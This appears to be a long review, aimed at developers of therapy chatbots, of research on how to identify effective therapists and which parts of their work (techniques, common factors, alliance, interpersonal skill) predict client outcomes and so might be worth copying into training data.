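Constantino and colleagues had outcome data for 50 therapists in American community clinics, drawn from the records of 1,363 past clients, about 27 per therapist. The clients had completed a questionnaire covering 12 areas, including depression, anxiety, sleep and substance misuse. For each area, the researchers predicted how much each client would improve, using a model built from the records of about 28,000 other people. They called a therapist effective in an area if clients reliably did better than predicted, ineffective if they reliably did worse, and neutral otherwise. The therapists, who had not seen these results, rated their own effectiveness in each area.

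In 11 of the 12 areas, the therapists' ratings matched their records no better than chance. Psychosis was a weak exception. None of the six therapists with good records on psychosis rated themselves as effective, and only one of the six with poor records recognised that their records were poor. With 12 separate tests, there is also a 46% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

Many therapists also seemed overconfident. For anxiety, 82% rated themselves higher than their records justified, and for depression 76% did. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a therapist who answered "usually effective" counted as claiming to be effective, while the records classed therapists as effective only if their clients improved more than predicted. A therapist whose depressed clients usually got better, as most therapists' clients do, could answer honestly and still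 count as overconfident.

The finding that therapists' self-ratings matched their records no better than chance is more important for choosing exemplars, but it also has limits. The records were noisy, with a reliability of 0.56 for overall outcomes. In the average area, more than four-fifths of the therapists were neutral, which left few good or bad records to recognise. A therapist with fairly good self-knowledge could therefore have scored poorly. The study gives no reason to rely on self-assessment, but it does not prove that therapists know nothing about their own strengths.

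Constantino and colleagues also found that therapists who underrated themselves in more areas had clients with better overall outcomes. They interpret this as a benefit of humility, and cite earlier research in which therapists with more professional self-doubt got better results on clients' relationship problems. But a simpler explanation is possible, because the study used the same clients to judge whether therapists underrated themselves and to measure overall outcomes. If therapists are only guessing, those with excellent results will tend to guess too low and those with poor results too high, however humble they are.

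The researchers recognised this risk and repeated the analysis while holding constant the number of areas in which a therapist had a poor record. The link between underrating and good outcomes remained. But they did not hold constant the number of areas with a good record, which most affects how much room a therapist has to guess too low. When they did so in the analysis of overconfidence, the link between overconfidence and worse average outcomes disappeared. In any case, a developer couldn't use humility to avoid checking therapists' records, because those records are needed to tell whether therapists underrate themselves.

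The team had collected these records for a randomised trial. In that trial, the 99 clients whom the researchers matched to therapists with good records on their main problems did better than the 119 whom the clinics assigned in the usual way, with an effect size of 0.75. That is surprisingly large given how little therapists usually differ, and one of the researchers runs the company that owns the questionnaire, so other teams need to replicate the result. But it is direct evidence that choosing therapists by their past outcomes can help clients.

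### Reputation among colleagues

Wallace (2015) looked for outstanding therapists by asking registered psychologists to name and describe up to three colleagues who they believed consistently got excellent results. The psychologists Len Jennings and Thomas Skovholt also used peer nominations in their research on "master therapists", whom they defined as "the best of the best".

Hill and colleagues list the usual grounds for such nominations. Therapists may name someone they would trust to treat their own family, someone whose clients speak well of them, someone who has won professional honours, or someone who has been invited to demonstrate their methods in workshops, books and videos.

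Therapists seldom see their colleagues at work, however. Goodyear and colleagues illustrate this with a parable about a planet whose inhabitants play a solitary game in 50-minute sets. Players talk about the game constantly and honour some as exceptional, but they keep score however they like and rarely watch anyone else play. A therapist's reputation may similarly depend on how well they write, teach or talk about cases, which may or may not go with good client outcomes.

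Jennings and Skovholt found that master therapists were eager learners, comfortable with ambiguity, emotionally healthy and skilled in relationships. Hill and colleagues value this research but concede that much of the work on therapists' personal qualities never linked those qualities to client outcomes. Without that link, the list describes qualities that therapists admire in each other, which may or may not help clients.

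*Outcome and Process Differences Between Professional and Nonprofessional Therapists in Time-Limited Group Psychotherapy* (Burlingame and Barlow, 1996) appears to be the most direct test of peer nomination, though it was small. It compared groups led by four therapists whom their peers had nominated as experts with groups led by four untrained people whom students had nominated as natural helpers. After 15 sessions and again six months later, the two sets of groups had almost the same outcomes. But the members had no serious psychological problems to begin with, so they had little room to improve on several questionnaires, and better therapists could not have shown their advantage on those measures.

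In an older and more famous study with a similar design, the psychologists Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley (1979) compared five therapists with seven college professors who had no training in therapy. They picked the therapists for their reputation, and the therapists averaged 23 years' experience. The clients, who were male students, improved on average about as much with the professors as with the therapists. Strupp later reexamined the data because he thought people had misread the result.

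Neither study can settle whether reputation identifies effective therapists. Both compared admired therapists with laypeople, but a developer needs to know how admired therapists compare with ordinary ones. Both studies were also too small. If therapists explain 5% of the variance in outcomes, the averages of two randomly chosen sets of four therapists will typically differ by about 0.16 standard deviations, even if each therapist sees an unlimited number of clients. Chance differences of that size could easily obscure a real advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly what a developer gains by picking the top tenth of therapists on a record of 27 clients.

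Research by Rønnestad's group suggests the opposite. In Rønnestad, Nissen-Lie and colleagues' *Expanding the Conceptualization of Outcome and Clinical Effectiveness* (2019), 18 Norwegian therapists with an average of 30 years' experience treated 48 clients, mostly in private practice. All the therapists also taught therapy, and according to Rønnestad's 2016 article, his group selected them by reputation. No client dropped out, and the clients kept improving after treatment ended. The article reports a preliminary before-and-after effect size of 1.45, measured three to four years after therapy.

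These are impressive results, and few studies follow clients for so long. But the study didn't include a comparison group of less admired therapists who saw similar clients. People who enter open-ended private therapy may have more money, motivation and time than clients of a public clinic, and some would have recovered over several years anyway. The study shows that therapists with high reputations can get very good results, but not that their reputations predicted those results.

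A proper test would not be especially difficult. If admired therapists were better than their colleagues by 0.2 standard deviations in client outcomes, a study would need about 32 admired therapists and 32 others, with 30 clients each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of that size is about the gap between an average therapist and one a standard deviation above average. The study would need 1,920 clients in total, fewer than a third of the number in Goldberg and colleagues' study. A large clinic that already records outcomes could ask its staff which colleagues they would send a relative to, and compare their answers with the records.

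### Three positions on expertise

Psychologists have argued about how much weight reputation deserves while this evidence is missing. Tracey and colleagues treat good client outcomes as a necessary test of expertise. They compare therapy with chess, where researchers identified the strongest players by their wins before studying how they think. Researchers who start from reputation may be studying therapists who do not get good outcomes. Tracey and colleagues add that therapists with expert reputations have not made more accurate clinical decisions than others. But they also say that nobody has shown that accurate clinical decisions lead to better outcomes, which weakens this point.

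Hill and colleagues count reputation as a sign of expertise, though they place it seventh among their eight criteria. They point out that therapists with strong reputations do better on tests of how they organise information about clients, and that master therapists in different countries resemble each other. They also cite two surveys of how mental health professionals choose their own therapists. Reputation ranked third of 16 considerations in 1988 and fifth of 20 in 2009.

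None of this evidence measures whether clients improve. The surveys show that therapists trust reputation, and the similarity among master therapists may only show that therapists in different countries admire the same qualities. In *The Promise and Challenge and Reality of Defining Therapist Expertise*, a mostly sympathetic reply to Hill and colleagues, Reese (2017) writes that their proposed dimensions of expertise so far rest more on clinical wisdom than on evidence.

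Rønnestad takes a middle position. He agrees that client outcome is probably the best criterion for expertise and that nobody should define it by reputation. But he defends reputation as an imperfect way to find experts, and objects that outcomes alone don't show what a good therapist does. He wants researchers to find therapists with exceptional results, perhaps through their reputations, and then study their sessions closely.

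In practice this is close to Tracey and colleagues' approach, since both would check outcomes before calling anyone an expert. They differ over whether admired therapists are a better starting point than ordinary ones, and there is too little evidence to say. For a developer, the answer affects only how many therapists' outcomes need measuring, which will be fewer if reputation is a useful filter. A developer who skips the measurement is relying on reputation alone, and nobody has tested that part of the argument.

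### What a famous name does for the client

A famous name may also help clients directly if it makes the therapist seem more credible, meaning more expert, trustworthy and likeable. *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes* pooled nine studies with 1,161 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.35 between therapist credibility and outcome. For ratings made after the first session, the correlation was 0.42. In the few studies that reported separate ratings for these qualities, perceived expertise had the strongest link with outcome. Clients' ratings of the treatment's credibility had a much weaker correlation with outcome, at 0.15.

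The review rates the evidence on therapist credibility as low-certainty, and results vary widely across studies. In three of the ten samples, the outcome was the client's own impression of how much they had changed, and the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64. A client who likes the therapist may generously rate both the therapist's credibility and their own improvement. The largest study, of 511 people in treatment for addiction, found a correlation of 0.01, and a study of agoraphobia found −0.02. In several studies, clients rated their therapist only after treatment had ended, when those who had recovered had good reason to think their therapist was an expert.

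None of these studies measured fame, so it is uncertain how much a famous name adds to a therapist's credibility, or how much the added credibility helps the client. If the added credibility does help, even a developer who selects therapists by outcomes would tend to favour famous ones because of an advantage that their transcripts don't contain.

A developer could try to use a respected therapist's credibility by telling users that the model had learned from that therapist's work. According to the review, people often find internet-based therapy less credible than therapy in person, so the name might help to reduce the difference. The developer could test this by randomly assigning users to the same chatbot with or without the therapist's name attached. Since both groups would use the same model, any difference in their outcomes would be the effect of the name.

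## Randomised trials: technique against common factors

A developer who has found effective therapists still needs to know which part of their work to copy. Suppose a woman sees a therapist about her fear of dogs. The therapist explains that avoiding dogs keeps her afraid of them, helps her list the situations she dreads, and goes with her to meet a dog. This is exposure, a specific technique. The therapist also listens carefully, takes the fear seriously and gives her hope of getting over it. These are called common factors because nearly every kind of therapy has them. Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether specific techniques or common factors matter more, and both sides now rely mainly on randomised trials.

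### The case for common factors

Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, traces the argument to the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig. In 1936 Rosenzweig noted that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and practitioners of persuasion therapy, a forerunner of cognitive therapy, could all point to patients they had helped. Because their theories contradicted one another, he suggested that the benefits came from something the treatments shared, such as emotional release or a coherent explanation of the patient's troubles. He opened his article with the Dodo's line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that everybody has won and all must have prizes. In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed the available comparative studies, concluded that all therapies worked about equally well, and called this the dodo bird verdict.

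Luborsky and colleagues only counted how many studies had found a statistically significant difference. Small studies miss most small differences, so this method makes therapies look more alike than they are. In 1997 Bruce Wampold and colleagues instead pooled the size of the difference in each comparison. They included only "bona fide" therapies, which *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* describes as treatments with a clear rationale and a real therapeutic purpose. They gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random, and found that the results scattered around zero no more widely than chance would allow if all the therapies were equally effective.

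Sanders repeated the test with 165 trials and 13,370 participants, and this time the results varied more than chance would explain. Some therapies therefore probably work better than others, but the family a therapy belongs to seems to matter little. Two therapies from the same family, such as two versions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), differed by 0.24 standard deviations on average, regardless of which did better. Two from different families differed by 0.28, which is not reliably more. Both figures are too high, because when the direction of a difference is ignored, chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. In a trial of 65 people, the median size in this analysis, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.2 on a single measure by chance alone.

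When Sanders took account of which therapy did better, CBT beat other families of therapy by an average effect size of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23). At that size, a randomly chosen CBT client would do better than a randomly chosen client of another therapy about 54% of the time. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, draws on more than 1,000 trials and reports that for most disorders there is no evidence that CBT is more effective than other therapies.

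The benefit of having therapy at all is much larger. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* estimates an effect size of about 0.5 in Western trials. That estimate leaves out imprecise studies and a few extreme ones. It also leaves out the few studies with negative results, which will have raised it a little.

Supporters of common factors often compare shares of variance in outcome. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* (Bo, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 0–1% for differences between treatments and 5–9% for differences between therapists. Because variance is in squared units, these figures exaggerate the contrast. If two treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations in outcome, the choice between them explains about 1% of the variance. If therapists explain 5%, a therapist one standard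 deviation above average and another the same distance below differ by about 0.45 standard deviations in outcome. In this example, therapists differ roughly twice as much as treatments, although they explain five times as much variance.

Wampold's theory, the contextual model, leaves room for techniques. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes the model as beginning with a basic bond between client and therapist. Therapy then helps through contact with a caring person, the hope that comes from having an explanation and a plan, and tasks that lead to healthier behaviour. The client needs some such tasks, but tasks from many different schools would work. *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024), which Wampold co-wrote, still defends a similar view.

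### Therapy without the special techniques

If common factors produce most of therapy's benefit, therapy should still help when the therapist leaves out the special techniques. Non-directive supportive therapy comes close to therapy without them. For example, *Interpersonal vs. supportive group psychotherapy for depression attributed to work stress* describes a planned trial in which supportive therapists may listen reflectively, respond with empathy and encourage hope, but must not use specific cognitive, behavioural, interpersonal or psychodynamic methods.

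In *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*, Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies and found that supportive therapy beat control conditions by an effect size of 0.58. They estimated that 33.3% of the improvement clients make in a full therapy also occurs in control groups, that supportive therapy adds 49.6%, and that specific techniques add the remaining 17.1%. By this estimate, supportive therapy achieves about three-quarters of the improvement that a full therapy adds beyond that seen in control groups (49.6 out of 66.7).

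Clinicians often cite a similar split from a 1992 pie chart, in which the psychologist Michael Lambert attributed 30% of change to common factors and 15% to techniques. In a 2019 review, Cuijpers and colleagues warn that Lambert's percentages were rough impressions from the literature. They also advise great caution with the 2012 figures, because most of the studies had a considerable risk of bias.

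The 17.1% attributed to techniques may be too high, at least for depression. According to National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis*, other therapies' advantage over supportive therapy disappeared after the 2012 analysis controlled for researcher allegiance, the researchers' belief that one treatment is superior. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), which pooled 48 trials with 5,075 participants, found that supportive therapy had an effect of 0.53 over control conditions. It concludes that supportive therapy may do slightly worse than other therapies only because some researchers designed it to fail. *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* makes the same criticism and cites a 2021 analysis in which supportive counselling was less effective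 across all trials but not in those with a low risk of bias.

Clients in supportive therapy may still do some of what a therapist using a specific technique would have assigned. For example, a woman who has spent an hour talking about her loneliness may ring a friend that evening without being told to. Comparing a technique with supportive therapy therefore tests whether therapists need to prescribe such steps, but gives much less information about whether clients need to take them.

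Component studies test techniques more directly. In one kind, the dismantling study, researchers randomly assign clients to a full treatment or to the same treatment with a part removed. In a well-known example, described in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, Neil Jacobson and colleagues compared three treatments for depression. One group received full CBT, another received CBT without the work on deep-seated beliefs, and the third received only behavioural activation, in which clients plan and carry out rewarding activities. The three groups did about equally well.

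The pooled results are mixed. A 2001 analysis of 27 component studies found no loss from leaving a component out. A 2013 analysis of 66 studies also found no loss, but found a small gain from adding a component to an existing therapy. In 16 studies of depression treatments, the full version beat the reduced one by an effect size of 0.21. Cuijpers and colleagues report all three analyses in their 2019 review and point out that the depression studies were far too small. Only one had more than 19% of the participants needed to detect the effect in question. That study added training in managing emotions to CBT and found a benefit.

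Dismantling studies can also miss an active component because another one has the same effect. For example, a man may stay in bed because he believes his friends are tired of him. The therapist could get him to visit them, and their welcome might change his mind, or could get him to question the belief, after which he might decide to visit them. A study could find no loss from removing either technique alone, even though he would have stayed in bed if the therapist had used neither.

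### The case for technique

Differences between therapies are larger for some conditions than the average across all conditions. The table shows some of the meta-analyses in Cuijpers and colleagues' 2019 review. A positive number means CBT did better than the other therapies.

| Condition | Treatment compared with other therapies | Number of comparisons | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
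| Depression | CBT | 41 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |
| Anxiety disorders | CBT | 13 | 0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) |
| Psychotic disorders | CBT | 22 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| Eating disorders | CBT | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Trauma-focused CBT | 10 | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.83) |

Researchers have mostly compared therapies for depression, where the choice of therapy seems to matter least. It matters more for PTSD, where trauma-focused therapists help clients revisit memories they have been avoiding. The review also cites a 2014 analysis in which CBT outperformed psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety with an effect size of 0.56, although the confidence interval was wide, from 0.11 to 1.03.

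More recent analyses try to isolate the effect of exposure. A component network meta-analysis combines trials of treatments that use different mixtures of techniques and estimates what each technique contributes. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* did this for 18 components. Exposure reduced PTSD symptoms by an estimated 0.85 standard deviations, although the interval was very wide, from 0.06 to 1.60. No single component had a clear effect on depression. We would expect this pattern if exposure acts on fear in particular.

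*Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia* compared treatments with psychoeducation, which also gives clients an explanation of their problem. CBT raised the likelihood of remission most, followed by purely behavioural and purely cognitive therapy, so an explanation alone does not seem to be enough.

These methods usually assume that the effects of components add up, but one technique might strengthen another or make it unnecessary. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* looked for such interactions and found none, but had too little data to rule them out.

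The standard psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is exposure, in which clients face whatever triggers their obsessions, such as a dirty door handle, without carrying out their usual ritual. Sanders found no eligible trial that compared CBT for OCD with a therapy from another family, so trials have not shown whether a serious therapy from another family works as well as exposure.

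Decisions about which therapies count as bona fide can also make treatments appear equally effective. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises a meta-analysis that had found no difference between PTSD treatments. The meta-analysis included 17 comparisons from 15 studies, while another review of the same period included 44 comparisons from 27 studies. The meta-analysis left out most trials of supportive therapy, the treatment that Britain's National Health Service most often offered to PTSD patients identified in primary care. Excluding weaker treatments makes the remaining ones look more alike. Supporters of common factors can reply that supportive therapy delivered under a researcher's restrictions poorly represents supportive therapy in ordinary practice. Both objections are reasonable, and it is hard to find a definition of "bona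 fide" that favours neither side.

Most head-to-head trials are also too small to show whether two therapies are equal. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that patients with depression would notice a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. A trial would need 548 people to detect that difference reliably. The average trial comparing CBT with another therapy for depression had 52, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 or more, which is larger than the 0.5 that Replication Index gives for the whole effect of therapy.

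Pooling small trials helps, but it doesn't remove their biases, and only 22% of 289 depression trials had a low risk of bias. The evidence also covers some therapies much more than others. Of the 331 depression trials in one analysis, 211 examined CBT and only 21 examined psychodynamic therapy, according to *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*.

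Researchers' allegiance to a particular therapy makes small differences even harder to interpret. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their results, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, larger than any in the table. Supporters of common factors conclude that allegiance could explain most of the apparent advantages of one therapy over another. It may explain some of them, for instance if researchers train and supervise therapists better in the treatment they prefer. But researchers may also prefer a treatment because it did well in earlier trials, and in that case correcting for allegiance would remove part of a real difference.

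### Changing or removing the therapist

Other trials keep the treatment the same and change who delivers it. Strupp and Hadley's small comparison of therapists with college professors varied both, because each group worked in its own way. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger and better controlled trial called SUMMIT. It enrolled 1,230 people in the United States and Canada who were pregnant or had recently given birth and had symptoms of depression.

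The researchers randomly assigned 613 participants to mental health specialists and 617 to non-specialists, who had no specialised degree or previous experience of providing mental health care. Both groups of providers offered weekly behavioural activation, either in person or remotely, and participants attended about six sessions on average. The main measure was the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30. Three months after participants joined the trial, average scores had fallen from 15.8 to 9.27 with non-specialists and 8.91 with specialists.

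The difference of 0.36 points is tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations judging by the width of the reported confidence intervals. The criterion for calling non-specialists "non-inferior" was ruling out a disadvantage of more than 0.89 points, and the trial narrowly met it, with an upper confidence limit of 0.86. That limit appears to come from a one-sided test, which is common in non-inferiority trials. A conventional two-sided 95% interval would reach about 0.96, just past the 0.89 margin. Even a disadvantage of 0.96 points would be less than 0.2 standard deviations, so specialists are at best slightly better at delivering this treatment.

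Anxiety scores were also almost the same in the two groups, and the researchers found no significant difference among participants with mild, moderate or severe depression. Results were similar even though 61% of participants had hoped for a specialist and fewer than 2% for a non-specialist. The non-specialists followed the treatment more faithfully, although fidelity did not correlate significantly with outcomes.

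Everybody in SUMMIT received behavioural activation, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the technique, from talking to a supportive person, or from the passage of time. But it is good evidence that people don't need years of professional training to deliver a short, structured treatment well, so the developer of a chatbot that delivers a similar treatment would have little reason to pay for transcripts of specialists.

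Another group of 15 trials, which began with 910 participants, randomly assigned people to receive the same treatment either from a therapist or as self-help with minimal contact. The two groups were equally likely to complete treatment, and their outcomes were broadly equivalent. This counts against the view that a warm relationship produces most of the benefit. It is less of a problem for the contextual model, because a good self-help book can still offer an explanation, a plan and a reason to hope.

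The same 15 trials also provided an indirect test of therapist effects, but the test was too weak to contradict the estimate of about 5% from outcome records. If some therapists are much better than others, outcomes should vary more among people who see a therapist than among people who all use the same self-help material. The pooled analysis found no such difference and presented this as evidence that individual therapists matter little. But a therapist effect of 5% would widen the spread of outcomes by less than 3%, and with the 723 people who completed these trials, the analysis could have reliably detected only a therapist effect of about 25% or more.

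### What to put in the training data

If technique matters most, a developer should collect examples of therapists following well-tested protocols, and choose the protocol to suit the client's problem. A model for people with PTSD would need many examples of therapists helping clients approach painful memories, including how they introduce the idea and respond when a client wants to stop. The therapist's reputation would hardly matter. The developer could also write the treatment's steps into the model's instructions, which would make it easier to check whether the model follows them.

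If common factors matter most, the training data should show therapists understanding clients accurately, agreeing on goals, offering a believable explanation and repairing misunderstandings. The therapist's school would matter less, so many more transcripts would be usable. But there would also be more reason to doubt that the same words would help as much when a machine says them.

The two kinds of data overlap heavily. *The process of change in psychotherapy* (2015) argues that common factors and techniques can't exist without each other in most face-to-face therapies. For example, a therapist who asks a frightened client to touch a door handle needs the client's trust, and may earn more of it if the exercise goes well. Rival schools may also use many of the same techniques under different names. Barth, Michlig and Munder (2014) set out to examine this possibility in depression trials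 in *Unique and shared techniques in cognitive-behavioural and short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy*.

Two therapies can reach the same result in different ways, as Cuijpers and colleagues emphasise. One might relieve depression by changing how clients think, and another by improving their relationships, with each change then spreading to the rest of their lives. Equal average outcomes therefore don't show that a model could say anything as long as it said it warmly.

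Equal average outcomes can also hide large differences between clients. Suppose half of all depressed people would recover only by becoming more active, and the other half only by resolving a conflict at home. Therapies aimed at activity and at relationships would each cure half of their clients, and a trial would find them equally effective. Yet giving each client the right one would double the number of recoveries. Real differences between clients are surely less neat, but there is plenty of room for improvement. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies* (Cuijpers, 2024) reports that only 38% of people treated for OCD or panic disorder responded to therapy, and 32% of those treated for social anxiety, so an AI that perfectly imitated current practice would leave most of these clients without a response.

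The trials that found therapies about equally effective compared complete treatments, each with its own rationale and tasks that followed from it. A model trained on transcripts from many schools might explain a client's panic as a false alarm in one session and as buried anger in the next, then suggest exercises that fit neither explanation. No trial of established therapies shows that such a mixture would work as well as any one of them. These trials therefore don't justify pooling transcripts on the grounds that all therapies are equal, because a model that mixes therapies this way isn't delivering the treatments they tested.

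## Session studies: what effective therapists say and do

A developer who trains a model on transcripts assumes that what makes a therapist effective shows up in the words. Researchers have tested something close to this by scoring recorded sessions and checking whether the scores predict client outcomes. Scores for how closely therapists follow a method predict almost none of the difference in outcomes. Measures of therapists' interpersonal skills predict outcomes better, but the most promising ones come from clients' ratings and a test with filmed clients, so a developer could not simply get them from a transcript.

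### Following the method

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies that compared client outcomes with observers' scores for adherence (following the prescribed methods) and competence (applying them skilfully). The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Even if the true correlation for competence were 0.07, competence would account for only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes.

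Depression was a partial exception. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that in the five depression studies that measured competence, its correlation with outcome was 0.28, or about 8% of the variance. But the same article describes a later, much larger study of 43 cognitive behavioural therapists and 1,247 patients with depression or anxiety that found no association. According to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes*, the most competent tenth of therapists in that study had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst. Competence may therefore matter mainly at the extremes, although each tenth was only about four therapists.

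Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, updated the analysis with 62 studies. Adherence still had no significant association with outcome. Competence correlated with outcome at 0.17 in studies that didn't account for which therapist each client saw, and the link was again strongest in treatments for depression and anxiety. In the seven studies that accounted for differences between therapists, the correlation was only 0.03.

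Chance could easily explain that drop. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and the second is based on 517 patients, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.21. The drop could also mean that therapists who score well on competence have other qualities that help their clients. Power and colleagues put more emphasis on "integrity", a combination of adherence, competence and avoiding methods from other therapies, which had a correlation of 0.23 with outcome after allowing for differences between therapists. Only three studies contributed to that figure, and researchers define integrity inconsistently, so it is a weak basis for choosing transcripts.

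Other research has found similar results. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a small but significant correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcome in therapy for children and adolescents. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found that neither adherence nor competence predicted how much patients improved in routine CBT in Stockholm, though with 85 patients the study could have missed a modest link.

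Technique may still matter despite these low correlations. Many of the studies come from clinical trials, and if every therapist in a trial delivers the treatment well, differences in competence can't explain much of the variation in outcomes. Power and colleagues suspect that the link is stronger in ordinary clinics, where therapists vary more. *Treatment adherence* also cites studies in which the link was curved or depended on the alliance, so a therapist might do badly either by ignoring the manual or by following it too rigidly.

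The ratings may also partly reflect the client. A motivated client who has done the homework makes it easier for the therapist to run a smooth session, and will probably recover sooner anyway. Webb and colleagues found weaker links between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance, as we would expect if observers give higher marks when therapist and client get on well. A developer who pays supervisors to pick out skilful sessions may therefore be selecting sessions with easy clients. Using competence scales to set rewards in training would have the same problem.

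### The alliance

The alliance is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. It predicts outcomes more consistently than adherence or competence. Flückiger and colleagues (2018) drew on more than 300 studies and found that a stronger alliance went with better outcomes regardless of who rated the alliance, in every type of therapy they examined, and both online and face to face. In an earlier review, the average correlation was 0.21, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance in outcomes.

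This correlation could arise because some therapists are better at building alliances, because some clients are both easier to work with and quicker to recover, or because clients rate the alliance highly when they already feel better. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a continuing debate over whether the alliance is only a by-product of what clients bring to therapy or of other things that happen in it.

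In *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation*, Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) separated the therapist's contribution to that correlation from the client's. They used records of 331 clients and 80 therapists from American university counselling centres. Clients rated the alliance before their fourth session, and the outcome was their final score on the OQ-45, adjusted for their initial score. The researchers tested whether therapists with higher average alliance ratings also had better average outcomes. They also tested whether clients who rated the alliance higher did better than other clients of the same therapist.

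Alliance ratings were clearly related to outcomes only in the comparison between therapists. For each extra point in a therapist's average alliance rating, clients finished 0.33 points lower on the OQ-45, which means less distress. Among clients of the same therapist, each extra point was associated with a final score only 0.08 points lower, which was not reliably different from zero.

Suppose two clients give their therapists the same rating, but one therapist's average rating is a standard deviation higher than the other's. The model predicts that the higher-rated therapist's client will end therapy 4.4 points better off, or about 0.22 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that clients give high ratings simply because they are recovering. If that were the only reason, two clients who gave the same rating should do equally well, whoever their therapist is.

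Therapists in the study had about four clients each on average, clients were not randomly assigned to them, and clients who left before the fourth session were not included. With so few clients, each therapist's average rating is noisy, but this noise would make the two comparisons look more alike, so it can't explain the gap between them. The gap might exist because some therapists regularly saw healthier clients, who were both easier to get on with and more likely to recover.

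Later evidence partly supports the finding. In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) pooled 827 results from 152 studies and used the number of patients per therapist as an indirect measure of the therapist's contribution. In a study with one therapist, alliance ratings vary only within that therapist's caseload, but in a study with many, they also vary between therapists. The number of patients per therapist helped predict how strongly alliance correlated with outcome, even after the team adjusted for who did the rating and how the study was designed. The few studies that directly compared patients both within and between caseloads have had conflicting results, as Coyne notes in a doctoral dissertation, so the contribution within a caseload may vary between settings.

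If Baldwin and colleagues are right, a developer should look for therapists whose clients generally report a strong alliance and use all of those therapists' sessions, including the awkward ones. Choosing only the highest-rated sessions would mostly select agreeable clients. User ratings of a chatbot could mislead in the same way, since the users who like it most may not be the ones it helps most.

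### A test with filmed clients

Alliance ratings identify therapists who work well with people, but collecting them takes many clients. Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, tried a quicker method. They chose scenes with four difficult clients from an archive of recorded therapy and hired actors to re-enact them. One angrily insists that the therapist can't help, another is silent and withdrawn, a third will accept only the therapist's opinion, and the fourth implies that the therapist isn't worthy of him.

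Therapists sat alone with a computer, watched eight clips of about two minutes each, and replied aloud at set moments as if the client were in the room. Two psychologists scored the recorded replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness, hopefulness and verbal fluency. The psychologists worked at other universities and did not know who the therapists were or how the therapists' clients had done.

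The researchers compared these scores with the records of 1,141 clients whom 25 of the therapists had seen at a university counselling centre. Clients improved by about one OQ-45 point per session on average. Those whose therapists had scored higher on the test improved faster, with a correlation of 0.47 across therapists. Therapists also filled in a 90-item questionnaire about their own social skills, but their answers did not predict clients' improvement.

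The effect on clients is smaller than a correlation of 0.47 may suggest, because the correlation describes differences between therapists, which are small compared with differences between clients. In the study's model, the gap between the lowest and highest scorers on the test corresponds to about half a point of extra improvement per session, or 4 to 5 points over an average course of nine sessions. The study's threshold for reliable change on the OQ-45 was 14 points.

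The estimate is also uncertain. Anderson and colleagues left out one therapist whose clients had improved far more slowly than anyone else's, and with the remaining 24, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.73. More than three-quarters of the outcome data came from before the test, so the scores were mostly compared with past results. Therapists may have sounded more hopeful and persuasive because their clients had been doing well.

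An earlier experiment by Anderson's group, which the article summarises, avoided that problem by measuring people's interpersonal skills before the therapy began. The researchers recruited doctoral students in psychology and in unrelated subjects such as biology and history, selected some with high interpersonal skills and some with low, and had each of them see clients for seven sessions. The high scorers' clients had better outcomes at the end of therapy and three months later. The experiment was reported in a conference paper and needs repeating on a larger scale, but its results make it less likely that past success with clients explains the whole result.

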